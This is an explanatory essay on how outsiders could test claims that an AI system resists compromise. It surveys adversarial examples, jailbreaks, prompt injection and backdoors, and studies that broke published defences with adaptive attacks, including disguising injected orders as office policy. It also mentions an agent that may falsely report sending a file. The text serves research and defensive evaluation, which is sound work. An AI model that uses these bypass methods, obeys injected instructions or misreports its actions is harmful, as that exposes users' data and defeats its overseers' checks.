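# What evidence would convince sceptical outsiders that a superhuman AI system resists compromise

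## What does it mean to claim that a system resists compromise?

To compromise an AI system is to make it break the rules set by its developers or operators. An attacker can do this through the system's inputs, its training data, or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves. Researchers call the study of such attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces early attacks of this kind to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004.

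A developer that says its system resists compromise may mean that attacks seldom work, that they take too many resources to be worth mounting, or that no successful attack exists. Outsiders need different evidence for each claim. They also need to know which attacks the developer has in mind.

### The main kinds of attack

The attack that researchers have studied longest is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a model $f$ labels images and gives a photograph $x$ of a stop sign the correct label $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ (delta) to the image and succeeds if $f(x + \delta) \neq y$. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts only small changes, those with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ (epsilon)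 is a limit fixed beforehand. A common choice is to measure the largest change to any single pixel and set $\epsilon$ at 8/255. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, so no pixel may move by more than eight steps, and a person still sees the same stop sign. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to push each pixel instead of guessing.

The ceiling on how much an attacker may change an image exists because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would also change the label, and nobody would call that an attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reason doesn't apply to language models. A developer wants its chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. There is no original input to stay close to, so the attacker may write anything. The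 paper adds that even the bounded problem with images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all such requests, so a user who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. A third party hides instructions in something the user's AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. NIST attributes this weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and the material they read through the same channel, so nothing reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from those in a stranger's email.

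In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips material into the training data, which developers gather from too many websites to inspect in full. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular word or pattern appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. NIST describes backdoors whose trigger phrase acts as a universal jailbreak. An attacker who can alter the weights directly needs no trigger, because further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

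### A mail agent and its attacker

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads its incoming email, answers routine messages and can send files from the company's drive. The agent's developer claims that no incoming message can make it send a file to an unauthorised address.

Testing that sentence requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can change and what resources he has. The attacker wants a file, such as next year's price list. He can change the text of his messages, but not the agent's weights or the list of authorised addresses. His knowledge may range from black-box access, where he sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where he also sees the weights and internals. NIST acknowledges that white-box access is a strong assumption, but recommends studying attackers who have it because they show how a system performs in the worst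 case. An attacker who knows which defence he faces can design an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. He might be able to send ten messages or ten million.

Each of these entries involves decisions that are easy to miss. Mail from a known sender can be hostile too. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of memory attacks on personal agents, lists ways hostile text can arrive even when every technical check on the sender passes, including hijacked accounts, forwarded messages and mailing lists. What the attacker can observe also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses an agent whose user approves the exact wording of each reply. An attacker who only reads the replies learns nothing he should not, but one who can also time them can work out whether a piece of private data matches the approved text.

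It is also not obvious what counts as a break. In another of Dongol's examples, a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker hides the order "send your calendar" in an email that is not a meeting request, and the agent obeys, although the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the hidden order also extracts a password reset code, the attacker has gained something that no honest request would have produced. The mail agent's developer defines a break by where files are sent, so an agent that obeys a hidden order to send the price list to an authorised colleague has been hijacked without breaking the claim. It is unclear whether pasting the price list into the body of a reply would break it, and an outsider should insist before testing starts that it does.

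Evidence that an agent was compromised has to come from the mail server, because the agent may report that it has sent a file when it has not. *GreyZone* (2026), a work on testing agents, therefore counts a leak as proved only if protected information reached an unauthorised recipient. Apparent successes of the defence need the same caution, since an attack that timed out or a message that never arrived does not show that the agent resisted anything.

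In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require a claim of robustness to specify the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the result that would count as acceptable. Evidence gathered under one condition does not apply to another.

### Three claims of rising strength

With the threat model fixed, the developer could still be claiming any of the following:

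- **A rate claim:** at most one hostile message in 1,000 gets a file out.
- **A cost claim:** getting a file out costs an attacker more than a million dollars.
- **An absence claim:** no message within the threat model gets a file out.

A rate claim is the easiest kind to measure but also the easiest to misread. The usual figure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and these can differ widely. VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts at a prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt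 figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so the attack must have succeeded quickly in some cases and needed many attempts or failed entirely in others.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a measured attack success rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the testers sample. The attack procedure can make a large difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, attacked an email assistant with a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. An automated red team (people or, as here, software attacking a system to test it) that kept reworking the circumstances described in the message succeeded 96.7% of the time.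 Outsiders learn even less from rankings. Anthropic has reported that its model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but that ranking doesn't show how often the attacks worked.

A rate claim allows for some successful attacks, so a single one does not refute it. If testers send the mail agent 10,000 hostile messages and ten get a file out, the developer's ceiling of one in 1,000 has held, but thirty would refute it. Even a claim that survives testing may give the company little protection. An attacker can easily send 1,000 messages, and if each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of getting a file is 63%.

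A cost claim deals with that by including the attacker's budget. Anthropic came close to making one when it released Claude Fable 5. According to HEAL Security, the company said that outside bug bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator said he had got past the model's safeguards with a team of cooperating AI agents. Even a genuine success would not by itself refute a cost claim, because a working attack doesn't show how much it cost to find. To refute the claim, somebody has to document a whole campaign, including the failed attempts, that cost less than the stated sum. Preferably they would do it twice, because one cheap success may be luck. It is also hard to hold anyone to a cost claim without a date, because the cost of attacks falls over time. The first universal jailbreak may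 cost a fortune to find but nothing to copy, and a better attacking model can make the next one cheaper to find.

An absence claim covers every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has thought of. If it is true, the success rate within those limits is zero, however large the attacker's budget. For images, Jung and Szyller write the claim as $f(x + \delta) = y$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, and a mathematical proof can establish it for some models. A single $\delta$ within that bound that changes the label disproves the claim. Likewise, one successful email disproves the claim made by the mail agent's developer, no matter who wrote the email or how many others failed before it.

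The meaning of such a claim depends largely on the words "within the threat model". *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, recounts the case of seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers had proved that information could flow through its storage only as the security policy allowed. Five years later, a processor flaw called Spectre let information leak by a route the proof did not cover. Customers who had taken "proved secure" to mean that nothing could leak were wrong.

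The mail agent's developer has made an absence claim, since the claim covers every incoming message. A table of success rates would support only a weaker claim.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proving that a system resists compromise falls on its developer, which profits if people believe the claim and knows far more about the system than outsiders do. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher presented what he took to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had circumvented the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. All of this may be correct, but Anthropic was judging its own case, and an outsider could not have carried out the usage review. Rando and colleagues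 add that developers often update closed models without notice, so outside testers may not even know which version they attacked. European law also places responsibility on the provider for systems it classes as high-risk. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that Articles 15 and 16 of the EU's AI Act require the provider to ensure that such a system is robust and secure.

There is also a logical reason. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) observes that people can see a system fail but can never see that it is secure. Years without an incident are compatible with an undiscovered flaw. If outsiders had to refute the claim, a developer could win simply because the outsiders had run out of time or money.

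Herley's argument also applies to the sceptic, and this was his main point. Someone who says a system is insecure without naming a date by which it will fail can never be proved wrong either. They can demand another safeguard whenever someone imagines a new attack, but no observation would ever give them a reason to drop one. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

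Outsiders would learn nothing about a system from a standard that no system could meet. The strictest formal definition of confidentiality requires that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's data. Dongol shows that the calendar assistant fails this definition just by doing its job. An agent that refuses every request, however, passes any security test but is useless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that some trade-off between security and usefulness is unavoidable. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. An agent will eventually believe a false statement if it trusts such emails, and will turn down refunds that really were approved if it ignores them.

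Medicine faced a similar difficulty. Kaur recalls that regulators took the absence of observed harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide. They kept relying on trials, but began to require ones large enough to support the maker's claim. Applying the same standard to the mail agent divides the work fairly between developer and sceptic. The developer should provide evidence strong enough to support its claim and show that the agent still answers the mail, while the sceptic should provide a threat model and state in advance what result would satisfy them.

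### Superhuman defenders and superhuman attackers

The word "superhuman" can describe either the system under attack (the defender) or the attacker. A superhuman defender does its own job better than people do; for example, a mail agent might handle correspondence better than any clerk. A superhuman attacker, in practice another AI, finds weaknesses that the best human testers miss.

A system can be good at its work and still be easy to compromise. Ability may help, since an able agent should see through clumsy tricks. But NIST describes a family of jailbreaks that depend on ability, in which the attacker puts a request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training never covered. As a model comes to understand more, the gap between what it understands and what that training covered can widen. Intelligence also cannot make up for missing information. If nothing within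 the agent's reach shows whether the head of department approved a refund, even a very intelligent agent has to guess.

Rates and costs both depend on who is attacking, so a figure measured against human testers may not hold against a superhuman AI that searches better than they do. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the strongest attacks on language models at the time often came from human experts rather than automated search. An absence claim, which says that no working message exists, does not depend on the attacker's skill, but testing can never establish it.

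## Why do researchers distrust claims of robustness?

Researchers distrust claims of robustness because so many have failed. Between 2017 and 2025, five studies re-tested 52 defences, a few of which appear in two of the studies. Each defence had come with evidence that it worked. In 50 cases, the re-testers got past the defence or showed that it was much weaker than its inventors had reported.

### Ten detectors

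By 2017, attempts to make image classifiers label altered images correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to build detectors that would reject those images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists but uses a stronger attack than its inventors had tried. Six did much worse than their inventors had reported. One of the six had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

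Carlini and Wagner next designed attacks with full knowledge of each detector. Several of the schemes trained a neural network to recognise altered images, and one of these caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When they aimed the attack at the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the image were only about 10% larger.

Another detector worked because of a quirk in the test images. Its inventors had noticed that altered digits differed from ordinary ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border around each digit, where the pixels are almost always exactly zero. The usual attacks happened to change those pixels, but an attacker could leave them alone. The difference did not appear in colour photographs, which have no such border.

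The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack designed to evade it. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, they would have reported a defence that partly worked. Instead they found out why the attack had failed, changed the quantity it optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to colour photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though people still couldn't see them. They considered this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken".

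### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences had the same flaw: they made attacks fail without removing the weakness the attacks were designed to exploit.

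To see how this happens, it helps to know how the usual attack on an image classifier works. The attacker calculates a number called the loss, $L$, which is high when the model gives the wrong answer. He then calculates the gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the slope of the loss for every pixel: whether making that pixel slightly brighter would raise the loss or lower it, and by how much. He moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change so that it stays within the limit $\epsilon$, and repeats this hundreds of times if necessary:

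$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ (alpha) is the step size, and Proj does the trimming.

Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model receives the image. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4. If the attacker nudges it to 0.44, the model still receives 0.4, so the loss doesn't change and the slope is zero. With no direction to follow, the attack leaves the image unchanged, and the tester records that the attack failed. But if the attacker pushes the pixel to 0.46, which is within the usual limit of 8/255, the model receives 0.5. Enough changes of this size may still produce the wrong label, but the slope no longer leads the attack to them.

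The attacker can recover a nearly correct gradient by rounding the image as usual but leaving that step out of the gradient calculation. This works because a rounded image is nearly the same as the original.

Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients, and rounding is only one way to produce it. Some defences alter each image at random, for instance by resizing it, so the slope differs every time and any single calculation of it is unreliable. Attackers can get around this by averaging over many random draws. Other defences pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows without limit, and the attacker has to replace the chain with something simpler.

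One defence relied on randomness, and its inventors had reported that their model still labelled 32.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack. They had dismissed a stronger attack, which accounted for more of the randomness, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also reduced the accuracy of another defence, which cleaned each image before classifying it, from a claimed 46% to 9%. Of the seven defences that hid the slope, they circumvented six completely and the seventh partially, with an attack that worked on 45% of images. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues did not refute the claims made for them.

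### Thirteen defences and their inventors' own attacks

An obvious remedy was for inventors to attack their own defences before publishing them. In 2017 almost none of them tried an adaptive attack, but about a third did by 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made the claims reliable. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Most of these defences had already faced an adaptive attack by their inventors, but the team circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

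For six of the defences, the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that the model still labelled correctly under attack.

| Defence | Inventors' figure | Figure under the new attack | What had gone wrong in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The defence broke up the slope on purpose, and the attacks tried were too weak to get round this |
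| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unnecessary calculations at the end made the slope unreliable |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after ten steps |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued a goal that could be reached without fooling the model |
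| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% | The inventors averaged the results of failed attacks instead of averaging the slope |

Some of these mistakes were very simple. For the ensemble diversity defence, tripling the size of each attack step cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking more steps cut it to 10%. The 44% accuracy left to mixup inference is about what the same model scored without the defence. Other mistakes were hard even for experts to spot. Tramèr and colleagues thought the inventors of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to hold.

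A common error was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still weak. They offered their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences, and the twelve groups that replied all accepted that the attacks worked.

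### The same pattern in language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for AI agents against prompt injection. Some tried to detect hostile instructions, some reworded or marked off text from outside sources, and one trained the model on examples of attacks it had resisted.

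Most of these defences seemed to help against ordinary attacks. An agent built on the small model Vicuna-7B obeyed the hostile instruction in 56% of 100 test cases without a defence, but in only 12% after the extra training. Zhan and colleagues then gave the attacker white-box access, which includes the model's weights, and tailored an attack to each defence. Every defence failed against the tailored attacks in more than half of the test cases. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but only 1% of the tailored ones. However, the study used only two small models, and an attacker who faces a commercial system usually can't see its weights.

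*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models and did not always assume such access. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer-security conference. It examined twelve defences, and the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

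They used four kinds of attacker and chose for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internals to work out which changes of wording would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when the defended system gives way.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
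- **Human attackers**, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of test scenarios, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95%. Many successful messages presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's, so reminding the agent of the user's request didn't help. The third defence, RPO, adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks, but a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 98% of test requests.

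Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested.

Four more defences are filters, separate models that inspect text for signs of an attack. The search attack succeeded in over 90% of scenarios against three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The messages that got through often read like ordinary office policy. A stricter filter might have stopped more, but the filters were already blocking legitimate work. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or a filter from the company Protect AI.

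The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. Its inventors reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attackers got past it in every case with text that subtly redefined the task instead of openly giving a new order. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and flags an attack if the agent repeats its actions. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how it worked, and in 95% with that information.

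The results were less lopsided for GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant model tested. None of the fixed attacks worked on it, and the search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these figures, but did not test this.

In the 29 scenarios where people and the search attack could be compared, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds tried independently and the search attack ran only once per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. Human attackers were slightly ahead in 2025, but AI attackers have since overtaken people on some tests.

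Success rates per attempt were misleading here too. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submitted attacks worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by prompt sandwiching, yet competitors had beaten the defence.

Work from 2026 is more mixed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) again compared fixed with adaptive attacks, this time on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defences, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, a large gap but smaller than Nasr and colleagues had found. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that recent frontier models resist nearly all the attacks in a public arena where human red teams had earlier succeeded. It also cites evidence that automated optimisation works less well on larger and newer models. These models may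 be harder to compromise, or the attacks may not have kept up, as happened with image classifiers in 2018.

At least some researchers who design defences have become more careful not to treat a failed attack as proof of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents against an adaptive attack that learns from its own partial successes. Against most of the defended models, the attack had no partial successes to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks.

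### Adversarial training, a partial exception

The main defence to survive re-testing was adversarial training, in the form proposed by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The idea is to attack the model throughout its training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ (theta) that solve

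$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner part, the maximum, searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ to each training image $x$ within the limit $\epsilon$. The outer part then adjusts the weights to minimise the loss averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over those altered images. Because the search restarts as the weights change, the model is always trained on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, so memorising a fixed list of attacks isn't enough.

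Athalye and colleagues attacked a model trained this way and could not disprove the claims made for it. It still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by at most about 8/255 of its range. An ordinary model labels about 95% correctly when nobody attacks it and almost none under such an attack. The training therefore helped, but the model still mislabelled more than half the images. The training also gave only limited protection against changes measured differently from those it used.

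Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes made models less robust. Athalye and colleagues tested one combination whose inventors had claimed 80% accuracy under attack, and reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The ME-Net defence in the table also fell short, with 32% accuracy compared with more than 40% for the same type of model with adversarial training alone. The added defence probably weakened the attack used during training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

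Researchers have since adopted AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, as the usual test for such models. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and found that the reported accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points too high for most of them. A public leaderboard called RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 entries on it for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024.

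In 2026 researchers were still refining adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained models. This raised one model's accuracy under a combination of attacks by about five points but made it slightly worse at labelling ordinary images, a trade-off the paper describes as common. Progress is steady, but these tests used small photographs and strictly limited the attacker.

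The method is harder to apply to language models because the attacker can write anything and no limit $\epsilon$ bounds the inner search. In practice, developers train on a collection of attacks and hope that the model will generalise, as they did with MetaSecAlign and StruQ. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that such training is brittle when the examples don't cover enough strategies.

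### What past failures imply for a new claim

Suppose the developer of the mail agent from the previous section reports testing it against 5,000 known prompt injections, none of which made it leak a file. Nearly all the defences that later failed had similarly good results.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that five out of every 100 new defences work, and that all five pass their inventors' tests. Suppose that 90 of the 95 that don't work also pass, because inventors keep adjusting a defence until it does. An outsider who hears that a defence has passed knows only that it is one of 95, of which five work, so the chance that it works has risen from 5% to 5.3%. With other figures, a pass would still be weak evidence as long as defences that don't work usually pass too, and the five studies give good reason to believe that they do.

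The starting figure of 5% is much harder to justify. The fact that only two of the 52 defences survived doesn't justify it, because people who break defences choose their targets and may choose the ones that look weak. Someone who tries to break a defence and fails also has little to publish. The five studies are not independent either, since Carlini took part in four of them.

This selection effect probably makes the record look worse than it should, but it can't explain all of the failures. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their criteria, rather than picking out weak targets, and reported the two that held. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and state that they reported every result. Defences published at leading conferences had also passed expert review,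 so they were not especially careless work.

A more serious limitation is that the studies left out some kinds of defence. Athalye and colleagues excluded defences that came with a mathematical proof. Nasr and colleagues skipped designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an attack on such a design was certain to fail. The record therefore mainly concerns defences that depend on a neural network to recognise or withstand an attack, and it shouldn't count against defences that work differently. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a difference between the two kinds. An AI attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attempts on nine arrangements for protecting secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one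 that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each response before it reached the user, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The developer's claim also matters. The 2017 detector could not prevent an attack, but it forced attackers to make changes five times larger. That might support a modest claim that the detector makes attacks harder, but not a claim that no attack can succeed.

Whether an outsider should believe the claim about the mail agent depends on what stops the file from leaving. If the developer is relying on training the model to ignore hostile instructions, or on a second model to detect them, the outsider should expect the claim to be false, and 5,000 failed attacks from a known list should barely change that. Small research teams and competition entrants broke the earlier defences, so a superhuman attacker would presumably do at least as well. If the mail server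 itself blocks files sent to any address not on the approved list, the history of broken defences is little evidence about whether the claim is true.

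## What makes an attack test worth believing?

An attack can fail because the system resisted it or because the attack was weak, and both look the same in a table of results. A test is worth believing to the extent that it rules out a weak attack as the cause.

### The norms of adaptive evaluation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, several of whom had broken or built well-known defences, wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a guide to testing a defence properly. It deals mainly with image classifiers, but most of its advice applies to any system. Since testing can never show that no attack exists, they tell developers who have just finished a defence to act as attackers and do everything they can to show that it is useless.

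A claim of robustness needs a threat model because without one it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Critics have to keep to the threat model too. A tester who gets a file by stealing an employee's password has found something the company should know about, but he hasn't refuted the claim that no incoming message can make the mail agent send a file.

Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 work. A developer may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues give a fixed set of random numbers added to a classifier's output as an example of a bad secret. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the numbers by subtraction. The hidden instructions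 that tell the mail agent which messages to distrust are probably a bad secret too, because an attacker may be able to get the agent to repeat them.

Next, the attack has to target every part of the defence at once. Suppose the mail agent has a filter that screens messages and a model trained to ignore hostile instructions. A tester who finds some messages that fool the model and others that pass the filter still doesn't know whether any single message does both, because rewording a message to pass the filter may spoil its effect on the model. Carlini and colleagues also advise running the attack on a similar system without the defence. If the attack fails there as well, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defence works.

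Testers should keep increasing the effort they put into an attack until it stops helping. For attacks that improve an image step by step, the guide suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and some attacks have needed a million. Nasr and colleagues similarly gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their approach is better suited to testing a claim that no attack exists than a claim about how difficult an attack would be.

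An attack test that stops too early can make a defence look nearly perfect when it isn't. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw how the agent had responded in earlier rounds and changed its approach, while the agent began each round with no memory of the previous ones. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the first round was counted, but between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds, depending on the agent.

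When the success rate levels off, it may only mean that one method has reached its limit, so testers need several methods that differ substantially. Jain and colleagues pooled three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three found alone. Testers should score the pooled results case by case, counting a failure wherever at least one attack works. If one attack works on 30 of 100 images and a second works on a different 30, the defence has failed on 60, even though each attack alone succeeded on only 30%.

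Finally, developers should publish their code and the trained model so that others can repeat the test. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 re-test of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### Signs that a test has gone wrong

An outsider who can't repeat a test can still look for results that make no sense. Most of the warning signs in the guide are cases where a more powerful attacker did worse than a less powerful one.

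The clearest sign that an attack test is faulty is an unlimited attack that fails. Even an attacker who can change each pixel by only half its full range can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, leaving any model to guess. If a developer reports accuracy better than guessing under these conditions, the attack isn't working. The attack's success rate also shouldn't fall when the limit on changes rises, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed.

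Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and can still do everything a black-box attacker can. If the white-box attack does worse, the defence is probably hiding the gradient that the attack follows, as seven of the nine defences did in 2018. It is just as suspicious if random changes succeed on images where a carefully designed attack found nothing.

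A test with none of these warning signs may still be poor. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could meet their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences they knew, including adversarial training, did not meet all of it.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

A more direct way to check an attack is to try it on a system that is certain to have a weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares this with checking a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can reject just by pointing to the faulty line. Critics of a defence had usually been expected to break it, which is much more work than showing that its evaluation was unsound.

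Their binarization test works on one image at a time. The tester takes an image $x$ and makes many altered copies. Some of the changes are well within the limit $\epsilon$, and others are exactly at the limit. The tester keeps the defended network, written $f^*$, but replaces its last layer with a new one, $g$. He trains $g$ to give the original image and its near copies the label 0, and the copies at the limit the label 1. The altered model is

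$$h(x) = g(f^*(x))$$

If $g$ separates the two groups perfectly, then $h(x) = 0$ but $h(x+\delta) = 1$ for every copy $x+\delta$ at the limit. Each of those copies is a successful attack, because a permitted change has altered the label. If the separation isn't perfect, the tester skips the image.

The tester then runs the developer's own attack on $h$. If the attack finds nothing, it can't tell a robust model from a vulnerable one, so its failure against the original model is no evidence that the original is robust. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack was allowed, to see how hard the test was. If random changes do equally well, the attack's success on $h$ means little.

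Defences that include a detector need a second test, because an attack could pass the first while ignoring the detector, which may rarely react to the altered model's inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues add a test with the goal reversed, in which the attack must find a change that the detector does flag. An attack can pass both tests only if it takes the detector into account.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failed test shows that an evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a real weakness may be harder to find than the planted one.

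Outsiders could ask for something similar with the mail agent. The developer would give testers several copies of the agent, one with a deliberate flaw, such as a server that skips the address check for one unusual file type. If the testers miss the flaw, their failure to break the real agent is weak evidence that it is secure. The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the ones outsiders worry about, but it is hard to see how people could design one that only a superhuman attacker would find.

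### What training-time canaries show

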